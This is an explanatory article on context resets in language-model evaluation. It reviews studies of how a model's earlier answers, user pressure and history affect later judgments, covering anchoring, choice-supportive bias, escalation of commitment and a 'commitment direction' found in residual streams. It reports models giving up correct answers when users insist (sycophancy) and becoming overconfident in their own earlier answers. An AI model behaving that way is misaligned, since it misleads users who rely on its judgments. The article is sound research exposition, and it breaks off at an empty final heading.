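# Context resets in language-model evaluation: telling stable judgments from commitments to earlier turns

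## What does asking again in a clean context separate?

In a context reset, an evaluator asks a language model the same question again without the earlier conversation and compares the two answers. Suppose a teacher gives a model an essay and a rubric, and the model grades the essay B+. When the teacher asks whether the grade is fair, the model says it is and lists reasons. The teacher then pastes the same essay and rubric into a new conversation and gets an A−. The model may have defended the B+ because it would judge the essay that way in any conversation, or because it had already given that grade. Resets are a way to find out which, though one new conversation does not settle it.

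The problem comes up wherever a model makes judgments in sequence. Teachers and researchers use models to grade stacks of work, survey researchers use them as simulated respondents who answer one question after another, and programmers ask them to review code the models have just written. Readers of the results tend to count each judgment as separate evidence. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested that assumption by placing a random low score, presented as an earlier rating, next to each of 20 fixed texts. Seven of eight models then rated the texts lower.

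The controls come from methods older than language models. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, researchers give the same test twice and check how closely the scores agree. In crossover trials, each patient receives several treatments in turn, and researchers use methods to limit how much one treatment affects the response to the next. In blinded rating, raters should not see facts that should not affect the rating, such as an author's name or an earlier score.

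### Context, turns and sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the preceding text, called the context, to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software then samples one, meaning it draws at random according to those probabilities. The context can include the developer's instructions, documents, tool results and earlier turns of the conversation, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. Because of sampling, the same context can lead to different answers.

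A model called through an API retains nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and with the default settings in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The model follows a chat by rereading it, so an evaluator can reset the conversation by leaving out the earlier turns. The evaluator can also write the model's earlier replies, since Anthropic's interface accepts replies that Claude never produced. This lets the evaluator change one thing in a conversation and keep everything else the same.

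Statelessness also bears on the teacher's question about fairness. The question adds text to the context, and the model computes its reply from the longer text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game. If a model answers "7" when asked which number it had picked, the answer does not establish that it had picked 7 before the question. Similarly, the model wrote its reasons for the B+ after giving the grade, with the grade already in its context, though those reasons may match whatever produced it.

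With x for the question and y for an answer, the comparison is between two probability distributions:

p(y | x, no history) and p(y | x, history)

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* and define a belief shift as the change from the left-hand distribution to the right-hand one. A fresh answer, given after a reset, is a single draw from the distribution without history. An in-thread answer, given with the earlier turns still in context, is a single draw from the distribution with history.

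### Four sources of a difference

Sampling noise alone can turn a B+ into an A−. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to 0, at which the model should always take the most probable token, but even then the output is not fully repeatable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. They differed because the way servers group requests into batches slightly changes the arithmetic. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 completions were identical. For agents that carry out long tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that scores vary enough between runs with identical settings that a gain of 3 percentage points on a single run could be noise.

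A conversation may also contain information that the bare question lacks. For example, the teacher might have mentioned that the class had only twenty minutes to write. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) found that sending a model only the last message of a conversation produced a materially different answer in 44.7% of cases. Many of those last messages presumably made little sense alone. A model should use information from earlier turns, so a difference that arises for this reason is not a fault.

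Pressure from the user works differently, because insistence adds no evidence. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the model to ignore the earlier pressure. For Mistral-7B, on a benchmark of difficult questions from many fields, the probability of the wrong answer was still 0.659 higher than in a clean context. The experiment tested seven small open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and the size of the effect varied a good deal among them.

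The remaining influence is the model's own earlier answers. Armstrong (2026) isolated their effect in *Written Once, Read Differently* by writing either "Yes" or "No" into the model's previous turn and then asking a different question about the same subject. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, and nobody asked the model to be consistent, yet that token shifted the next answer in all 22 models. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes a related pattern, which it calls contextual inertia. Models stay close to their previous response to much the same degree whether the conversation ends in a right or a wrong answer, so this tendency can preserve mistakes as well as good answers.

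Carryover is any effect of earlier turns or items on a later answer, whether it comes from information, pressure or the model's own answers. The commitment effect, or conversational momentum, is the part caused by the model's own answers. Ordinary conversations mix these causes. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate, but 13.5% after reading and 1.7% after doing research on the web. These results can't be used to separate the effect of persuasion from that of information, because the debates were about moral dilemmas and safety while the reading was about politics, and in a debate the model also adds its own arguments to the context.

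### Why one fresh answer is not enough

Suppose that in a clean context the model gives this essay a B+ 60% of the time and an A− 40% of the time, but once a B+ is in the conversation, the model repeats it 95% of the time. Two fresh answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, while one in-thread answer and one fresh answer disagree with probability 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41%. The earlier B+ raises the share of B+ grades by 35 percentage points, yet the in-thread and fresh answers disagree less often than two fresh answers do. A teacher who compares one in-thread grade with one fresh grade can therefore conclude almost nothing, whether the grades are a B+ and an A− or two B+ grades.

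So the evaluator has to collect both the fresh and the in-thread answers repeatedly to learn how much each set varies. Twenty fresh answers estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 11 points, and a hundred with about 5. Each repeat must start from its own copy of the context. If the evaluator asks twenty times in one conversation, each answer joins the context of the next, and the agreement among them overstates the model's reliability. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times because sampled verdicts can disagree.

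Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, ran an experiment similar to the teacher's on reading reports from a graduate course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports either separately or in sequence, with all its previous gradings in context, and repeated each arrangement three times. The grades with and without history differed (p < 0.001). The students' relative standing also changed, as measured by an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two gradings preserve that standing exactly. The lowest correlation between separate runs without history, on the full set of 180 reports, was 0.67, so fresh answers disagreed with one another even at temperature 0. The correlation between grading reports separately and grading them in one of the two sequences was lower, at 0.374.

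That is good evidence that history did something beyond noise. It does not identify what, because the history held both the other students' reports and the grades the model had given them. Repetition cannot fix this. Write I for the information in a history, U for the user's pressure and A for the model's own answers. The total difference splits as follows:

p(y | x, I, U, A) − p(y | x, no history)
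= [p(y | x, I) − p(y | x, no history)]
+ [p(y | x, I, U) − p(y | x, I)]
+ [p(y | x, I, U, A) − p(y | x, I, U)]

A full reset measures only the sum. The last bracket is the commitment effect, and to estimate it the evaluator needs a context in between, such as a masked history, which keeps the user's turns and puts a placeholder where the model's answers stood. (The split also depends on the order of removal if the parts interact, as they may: a user's insistence probably weighs more when the model has already given way once.)

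When a model reviews its own work, a context reset can easily change two things at once. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song Tae-Eun argued that a model finds more errors in its output when it reviews that output in a new session. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reanalyzed the data, which covered 30 pieces of software, documentation and presentation text with 150 planted errors, after dropping one run of uncertain origin. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real, was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a fresh one, not a significant difference. Song also points out that the same-session reviewer could see the original request, while the fresh reviewer got only the finished work, so even a large gap could have come from either the new session or the missing request.

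Editing a single prompt can separate the influence of neighbouring items from that of the model's own earlier verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models of 4 to 9 billion parameters grade items in batches of 25. One student answer, which the human grader had marked correct, was graded CORRECT with probability 0.97 on its own and PARTIAL with probability 1.00 in one of the batches, so high confidence did not mean the judgment was stable. On short-answer grading and on judging harm in social-media comments, a new random batch changed 11–22% of decisions, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial edits such as renaming the items. Xie and Alanwar then edited single prompts and found that earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts mattered to a similar degree. Swapping in the verdicts from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in that batch's texts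 changed 9–26%.

### What a reset clears

A reset removes the earlier turns, including the information, pressure and answers they contained. Telling the model to forget or reset is no substitute, since the instruction only adds to the context. In Shnaidman's experiment, a retraction by the user, a system message or a request to verify the answer restored the model's clean-context behaviour in only 2 or 3 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Deleting the history restored it in all 14. Deletion was almost bound to work, because it leaves a prompt nearly identical to the clean one, so the failure of the instructions is the more informative result.

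A context reset does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. It also leaves in place any system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or product puts before the conversation. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces also have optional modes that store a conversation on the server, and a request that refers to a stored conversation brings back the old turns.

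A clean context is harder to get in consumer products. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for a reply in a new chat. Deleting the chat about the B+ does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. Even a temporary chat can draw on memories, a change Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* in late August. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that the user must choose "Unpersonalized" before the first message to exclude memories, custom instructions and plugins, and that ChatGPT may still make limited use of earlier conversations for safety purposes.

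For these reasons Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to test reliability through programming interfaces and in independent sessions. Lin also warns that some research software stores replies and returns the stored one when it receives an identical prompt. The second answer is then a copy of the first, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability.

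Agents that work with files need another precaution, because a new session starts with an empty conversation but may open files left on the disk by an earlier session. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a test in which the coding agent Claude Code graded fifteen exam papers twice, in fresh sessions a week apart, with the same rubrics, student files and settings. The gap was short enough that both sessions used the same version of the model.

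### Stable and correct

If the model gives the same grade in many independent clean contexts, that grade is a stable judgment, meaning that it does not depend on a particular conversation. Stability is not evidence that the grade is right, because a bias from training affects every fresh answer.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Portuguese essays, with three or more separate calls per essay. One or two calls were enough for a reproducible score. Yet the harshest and most lenient models scored the same essays 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, so at least one was wrong. Averaging more calls made each model's scores steadier but not as accurate as those of a second trained human rater.

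When a model changes its answer in a clean context, the new answer is not necessarily better. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh sessions partly because grading in isolation did best at placing the weakest reports in the bottom fifth. It placed 41.67% of them there, against 33.33% and 25% for the two sequences with history, which is consistent with five, four and three reports out of twelve. Xie and Alanwar, with 2,000 items per task, found that batching flipped up to a fifth of individual decisions but changed a standard measure of agreement with human labels by at most 0.033. Some students gained from having their answers graded in a batch and others lost, with little effect on the average.

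## How much does seeing its own earlier answer change a model's judgment?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used masked histories to measure the commitment effect on thousands of two-option questions. Models changed their earlier answer much less often when it was visible than when it was masked, and they became more confident in it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

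### Asking the same question twice

In the main experiment, a model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Each wrong option was the true latitude raised or lowered by 50%. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model that Google released in March 2025, got about 75% of these questions right. It had to reply "My answer is:" followed by a or b.

The researchers then sent a second prompt that contained the first exchange and asked for a final answer. Half of the versions showed the model's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model, supposedly trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and wrote its advice, which was the same answer as the model's, the opposite answer or no answer. Two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy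 made 36 versions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

To measure confidence, the researchers used the scores that the model computes for a and b just before it writes one of them. With x_a and x_b for the scores:

confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / [exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ)]

The constant τ corrects for overconfidence. The researchers set it to 3.3, the value at which the model's confidence best matched its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. If the score for a is 3.3 higher than the score for b, the uncorrected formula (τ = 1) gives 96% confidence in a and the corrected one gives 73%.

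Because a model keeps no memory of its answer between requests, the researchers could record its confidence, hide the answer and ask again. The same experiment couldn't be run on people, because they remember their answers. The researchers tracked confidence in the first choice, even when the model later switched.

The version with a hidden answer and no advice is the baseline. The model sees neither its earlier answer nor any new evidence about the city, so its answer can change only because of sampling (the researchers used a temperature of 1) or the wording of the second prompt. The version with a visible answer and no advice differs only in the answer and the sentence that mentions it, so the difference in results between the two versions estimates the commitment effect.

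### The effect on Gemma 3 12B

Gemma 3 12B changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. Those figures average over the three kinds of advice, which had very different effects:

| Advice | Earlier answer | Answers changed | Final confidence minus ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | at most 12.5% | +0.001 |
| None | Visible | 0% | +0.210 |
| Same answer | Hidden | near 0% | +0.051 |
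| Same answer | Visible | 0% | +0.090 |
| Opposite answer | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.300 |
| Opposite answer | Visible | 39.2% | +0.086 |

The 12.5% follows from the average, since 3 × 32.5 − 85.0 = 12.5. The last column compares the model's confidence in its first choice with the confidence a Bayesian calculation would give that choice.

Without advice, the model never changed a visible answer in 12,000 trials. It seldom changed hidden answers either, so seeing its answer lowered the change rate by at most 12.5 percentage points. With opposing advice, the reduction was 46 points. Most of the gap between 32.5% and 13.1% therefore comes from trials in which the supposed adviser disagreed.

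Keeping an answer when nothing has changed is reasonable, since a new draw would be no more accurate on average. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because the earlier answer was only a random draw from the model's own probabilities and carried no new information about the city. The model's confidence was almost exactly right when that answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when it was visible.

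Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option more strongly once they have chosen it. They compare it with an experiment in which people judged which of two directions a field of dots was moving in, then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased toward the first judgment. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) had already reported such a bias in language-model agents. Its size depended greatly on the wording of the prompt and on how much context the agents kept, and it was larger under perceived control.

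### Copying, context and authorship

The model might have kept visible answers by copying them, without processing the question again. To test this, the researchers had it pick the even number out of two, which it always did correctly, and wrote the wrong answer into its earlier turn. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, averaged over the kinds of advice, and 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it did more than copy. But a wrong answer to such an easy question is obvious, and the model may rely more on a visible answer when its confidence is low. On harder tasks that stretched over several turns, *Breaking Contextual Inertia* traced most failures to errors and misleading material in the model's previous responses.

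Another possible explanation was that text in the context influences the model more than knowledge stored in its weights. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model changed 33.2% of hidden answers and 17.2% of visible ones. Most of the effect therefore remained, with a gap of 16 points compared with 19 in the main experiment. In the paper's main text, the researchers call the two effects statistically indistinguishable, but in one caption they call the new one significantly smaller.

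The difference between hidden and visible answers disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. The model then changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones. This is the main evidence that models hold on to their own answers in particular and not to any answer in the context. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the researchers also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited it to change the other model's answer instead of its own.

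### Why one model can look both stubborn and easily swayed

Suppose a model has 80% confidence in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. Bayes' rule gives the confidence in b that the model should now have:

P(b | adviser picks a) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

An ideal reasoner would keep b but be less sure of it. If the adviser had picked b, the same calculation would give 90% confidence in b. Kumaran and colleagues computed this ideal change in confidence for every trial and divided the model's actual change by it. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its own answer, its confidence changed on average by 2.58 times the ideal amount after opposing advice and 1.095 times after agreeing advice. In the example, those ratios would lower its confidence in b to about 37% after opposing advice, making it switch, or raise it to about 91% after agreeing advice.

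The results for unreliable advisers show the same thing without an average. An ideal reasoner switches answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip. But when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its earlier answer, it accepted such an adviser's contrary answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, that threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96.

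When the model's answer is visible and the advice opposes it, the two errors offset each other. After the researchers subtracted the boost from the visible answer, opposing advice still moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence twice as far as it should have. But the model's final confidence was only 0.086 too high, and the larger Gemma 3 27B's was only 0.007 too high. An evaluator who tested only this condition could easily conclude that the 27B model weighs advice well. In an ordinary chat the model's answers are always visible, so whether it looks stubborn or easily swayed will depend largely on whether anybody disagrees with it.

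Training on human ratings may contribute, because it can reward deference to the user. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation. Such deference should also make a model give too much weight to advice that agrees with its answer, but the models did so only slightly.

### Other models of 2024 and 2025

GPT-4o answered 93% of the original questions correctly, so the researchers moved the two options closer together until it got 78% right. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones, a difference of 34.5 points, which is much larger than Gemma 3 12B's. With opposing advice, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones, so an experiment that used only opposing advice would have found almost no commitment effect in GPT-4o.

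OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, works through a problem at length before it answers. Averaged over the advice, it changed its answer 42.6% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible, on 150 questions per version. OpenAI's interface did not supply the scores needed to measure the model's confidence. It may have been reasonable for the model to keep some of the visible answers. The second prompt included the earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the answer could have carried information that the model would otherwise have had to work out again.

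For Gemma 3 27B, the average gap was 16.7 points, and opposing advice moved its confidence 3.4 times as far as it should have. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, but it changed its answer more often after agreeing advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). They interpreted this as a failure to follow the advice at all and did not analyse the model further.

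The pattern also held on other kinds of questions. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that they converted to four-option multiple choice. They fitted a regression that predicted the model's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice it received and whether its earlier answer was visible. Confidence was again higher when the earlier answer was visible. The same regression, fitted only to the factual questions, also closely matched the model's responses on school mathematics problems.

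### Models of 2026

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, came close to repeating the no-advice comparison on newer models. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 240 short accounts, they asked each model 21 times, in separate requests, whether the narrator had acted wrongly. They then copied one of the answers into a conversation and asked for a final verdict. Instead of masking the answer, they calculated how often a fresh draw would have disagreed with it.

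The effect is easiest to see when the copied answer was one the model rarely gave. Across nine models, a fresh answer would have given the opposite verdict 79% of the time, but with the unusual answer in the context, the models switched to the opposite verdict only about 33% of the time. When Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict without reasons, the models switched about 42% of the time, so part of the effect came from the accompanying text. Doubling the length of the reasons added little to the effect.

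Some models rarely changed their earlier answers. On the hardest arithmetic problems they received, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, whereas fresh draws would have disagreed 27–41% of the time. GPT-6 Astra changed one of 1,100 unusual moral verdicts in trials where the user either said nothing about the verdict or offered an opinion on it. However, its context also contained an encrypted record of its earlier reasoning, so the visible answer may not have been the only reason it kept its verdicts.

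The newer models differed much more in how they responded to disagreement. A user who was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict raised the rate of changed answers by 38.1 points for GPT-5 mini and 25.5 for Sonnet 5, but had no effect on Opus 5. The effect was about 40 points larger on accounts where a model's own 21 answers were split than on accounts where they all agreed. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma 3 12B switched more readily when it was less confident. The experiment cannot show whether these models give opposing advice too much weight, because the user's opinion came with no stated accuracy and there was no ideal response to compare with.

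A changed answer may also be a correction. When a user disagreed with its answers to the arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it changed wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers more often than wrong ones, usually without showing new work.

The evidence on whether newer models also become more confident is weak, because the studies relied on confidence that the models stated in words, which can miss large changes. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that a user could make a model abandon a correct answer by repeating the same assertion three times, while the model's stated confidence barely changed. No model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

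*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared models' stated confidence over five turns of one conversation with their stated confidence in five fresh contexts. The follow-up questions were neutral requests for more detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 3.2 percentage points less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study used only 15 questions per model, so this is weak evidence against a rise in confidence. The calibration results are more doubtful, because Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first fresh context and the second, even though nothing carries over between them. A measurement problem seems more likely than an improvement in the model.

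### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Models that favour their earlier answers might do the same. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini across four studies and 6,500 trials, and found the effect under some conditions but not others.

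Their first study adapted a classic experiment on people. o4-mini played a financial executive and chose one of two company divisions to receive $10 million. It then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. People in the original experiment gave the most money to the division first funded when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. After bad results, o4-mini gave that division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million.

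In another study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it never endorsed putting more money into the division, but it endorsed moving money to the other division only 12.6% of the time, so its advice is hard to explain as simple cost-benefit reasoning.

Escalation was common in the remaining two studies. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. These figures need some caution because the paper's reported allocations are inconsistent. It gives averages of 0.462 and 0.992 for two groups of almost equal size, but an overall average of 0.487.

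The last study used a single prompt. The model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model allocated 68.95% of a $50 million budget to that division.

### Do the two results conflict?

The single-prompt study does not test the commitment effect, because o4-mini had made no earlier decision. The researchers wrote the commitment into its role, along with financial reasons to favour the division. They also compared the result with an even split rather than with the result of the same prompt without the personal history.

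Two studies of sunk costs, meaning money already spent, have the same limitation, because the past spending was part of the scenario and not something the model had decided. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no such effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Mentioning an earlier investment changed its decisions by at most 1.9 points, compared with about 35 points in people.

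The study with two investment decisions is more relevant because o4-mini had its own earlier choice in the context and readily moved money away from it. But it had also received five years of financial results. Bad results are opposing evidence, which Kumaran and colleagues found models respond to too strongly, so their findings would also predict a move away from the failing division. The task had also changed from choosing a division to dividing a new sum, which makes the sizes of the effects hard to compare. A commitment effect is still possible, because Armstrong found that an earlier answer can influence a different question.

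The findings come closest to conflicting on the role of authorship. Gemma 3 12B held on to a visible answer when it was its own but not when it was another model's. After bad results, o4-mini gave $0.53 million less, out of $20 million, to a division it had chosen itself than to one a predecessor had chosen. Authorship may not be the reason for this difference, because the prompt included a warning that o4-mini's job depended on sound judgment, but only when o4-mini had made the first investment. The predecessor's division was also picked at random, whereas o4-mini may have preferred one of the two.

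Models also seem to differ in how readily they give up an earlier answer when new evidence contradicts it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested conversations in which new facts changed the correct answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of them and Qwen3-32B in 48%, while Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 mini did so in 5% or fewer. Some of those failures may have come from poor reasoning about the new facts rather than commitment. Masking would help separate these causes, and it would also settle the question about o4-mini. If the researchers hid o4-mini's first investment but left the financial results in place, any change in how it divided the $20 million would be due to its earlier decision.

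## What happens inside a model when its earlier answer affects the next one?

Hiding an earlier answer can show whether it affected the next one. To find out how, researchers need open-weight models, whose internal computations they can record and alter. Armstrong did this with 22 models and found that in each one, most of the effect of a one-word answer depends on a single direction in the model's internal states. Two other papers from 2026 describe agents that repeat their earlier actions and models that carry old reasoning into a new answer, both under the name "inertia". The three findings probably do not share one specific mechanism.

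### Changing one word

Armstrong chose 120 topics in four groups (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes/no questions for each group, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Six questions make 30 ordered pairs per topic, or 3,600 pairs in total. The models had between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Armstrong used a system prompt to instruct each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, inserted Yes or No as the model's answer to the first question, and recorded the probabilities of Yes and No for the second.

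The effect of the first answer on the second is the coupling, which is a difference in log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p(Yes) / p(No)]

coupling = log-odds after a first Yes − log-odds after a first No

Suppose we ask a model whether chess is physically demanding, and it answers Yes with probability 80% if its earlier answer was Yes and 50% if it was No. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is 1.39. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.6% give the same coupling, but the model would then answer Yes almost every time, whichever answer it gave earlier.

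Many of Armstrong's pairs were of this kind. In about two thirds of the test pairs for instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions, like chat models), the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when that question was asked alone. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found the same in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of Armstrong's models, whose forced yes/no answers were almost deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. A large coupling therefore need not change any answer. Still, the first answer moved the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, so some answers must have changed.

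A positive coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely. A negative coupling can be consistent, since calling a tomato a fruit is a reason not to call it a vegetable. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100% across models, and since all the models received the same questions, the logic of the questions cannot explain that spread.

### The commitment direction

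For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it. Armstrong ran each conversation up to the first answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracted one list from the other at the answer token:

d(q) = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

Here h is the list at a given layer and q is the question. The result, d(q), is the question's commitment direction. It does not depend on the second question, so Armstrong could test whether it predicts anything about the second answer.

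If two questions have similar commitment directions, a Yes to one tends to raise the odds of a Yes to the other. Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between the similarity of the directions and the strength of this coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, measured on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions' wording was and how similar the model's states were before it answered.

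Armstrong also intervened on these directions to test whether the model uses them, which a correlation cannot show. The intervention, called patching, added d(q) at the first answer in the No conversation, and Armstrong measured how much of the effect of a Yes this reproduced. At the layer where the directions predicted coupling best, patching reproduced 13–87% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models. Some shortfall is expected, because part of the information has already reached later tokens by that layer. When Armstrong split the patch into a part common to other topics and a part specific to the question, the specific part reproduced at most 16% of the effect.

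Ablation does the reverse and removes a direction. Armstrong averaged the commitment directions over many questions to get a shared direction g, scaled to length 1, and then changed the state h of every token across a band of layers:

h ← h − [(h · g) − m] g

The term h · g is how far the state lies along g, and m is its average value in ordinary text. The ablation gives every token the same value along g and doesn't change anything at right angles to g. It left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left 75–106% in the instruction-tuned models. The ablation worked equally well whether or not the model was nearly certain of its second answer, so the result does not depend on the near-deterministic pairs.

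The name "commitment direction" may be too specific. Armstrong computed the direction by subtracting No from Yes, so it presumably also represents the plain difference between yes and no. Removing it changes the answers to some questions asked on their own. Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of these answers and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%, and in both the average shift was almost as large as the model's typical confidence. Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, and the other 16 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no.

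The experiment also cannot show that the direction is specific to the model's own answers, because Armstrong always placed the first answer in the model's turn. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B held on to a visible answer only when they attributed it to Gemma itself. Repeating the ablation with answers from a user or another model would test whether the same direction is responsible.

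Other side effects were mostly small as long as Armstrong did not ablate g at the first token of the context. Many models direct most of their attention to that token, whatever it is. Ablating g there too made Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, about 15 times as high. When Armstrong excluded the first token, perplexity rose by 10% in that model and by at most 1.3% in the other 18.

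### Size, training and the system prompt

Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, copying the outputs of ten heads from the Yes conversation into the No conversation reproduced the whole coupling. In the models with 70 billion parameters or more, the ten most influential heads reproduced only 28–40% of it. Larger models apparently use more heads to produce the coupling, although the commitment directions predict their behaviour better.

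Instruction tuning changed the sign of the effect. Armstrong tested three base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, and their instruction-tuned versions. For each question, Armstrong added a fixed step toward Yes along g and checked whether the second answer moved toward Yes or No.

| Base model and tuned version | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that moved toward No |
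|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B → Instruct | 93% → 48% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | 63% → 44% | 21% → 43% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base → Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base → Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 0% → 96% |

The last two rows start from the same base model, so the difference between them comes from later training. All three base models changed in the same direction, though three is a small sample.

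Changing only the system prompt reversed the earlier answer's effect on the next one in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the prompt described the model as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when it described the model as a helpful assistant. The ten attention heads that had produced the effect under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. The cause is unknown, and Armstrong found no such reversal when comparing the two prompts in five other models.

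All of this concerns one-word answers that Armstrong wrote, in a simulated survey. Armstrong also turned off the reasoning that Qwen3 models can do before they answer. This may matter because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes at the hundredth turn of a task when their history contains more mistakes, but that Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on do not show this effect.

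### Agents that repeat themselves

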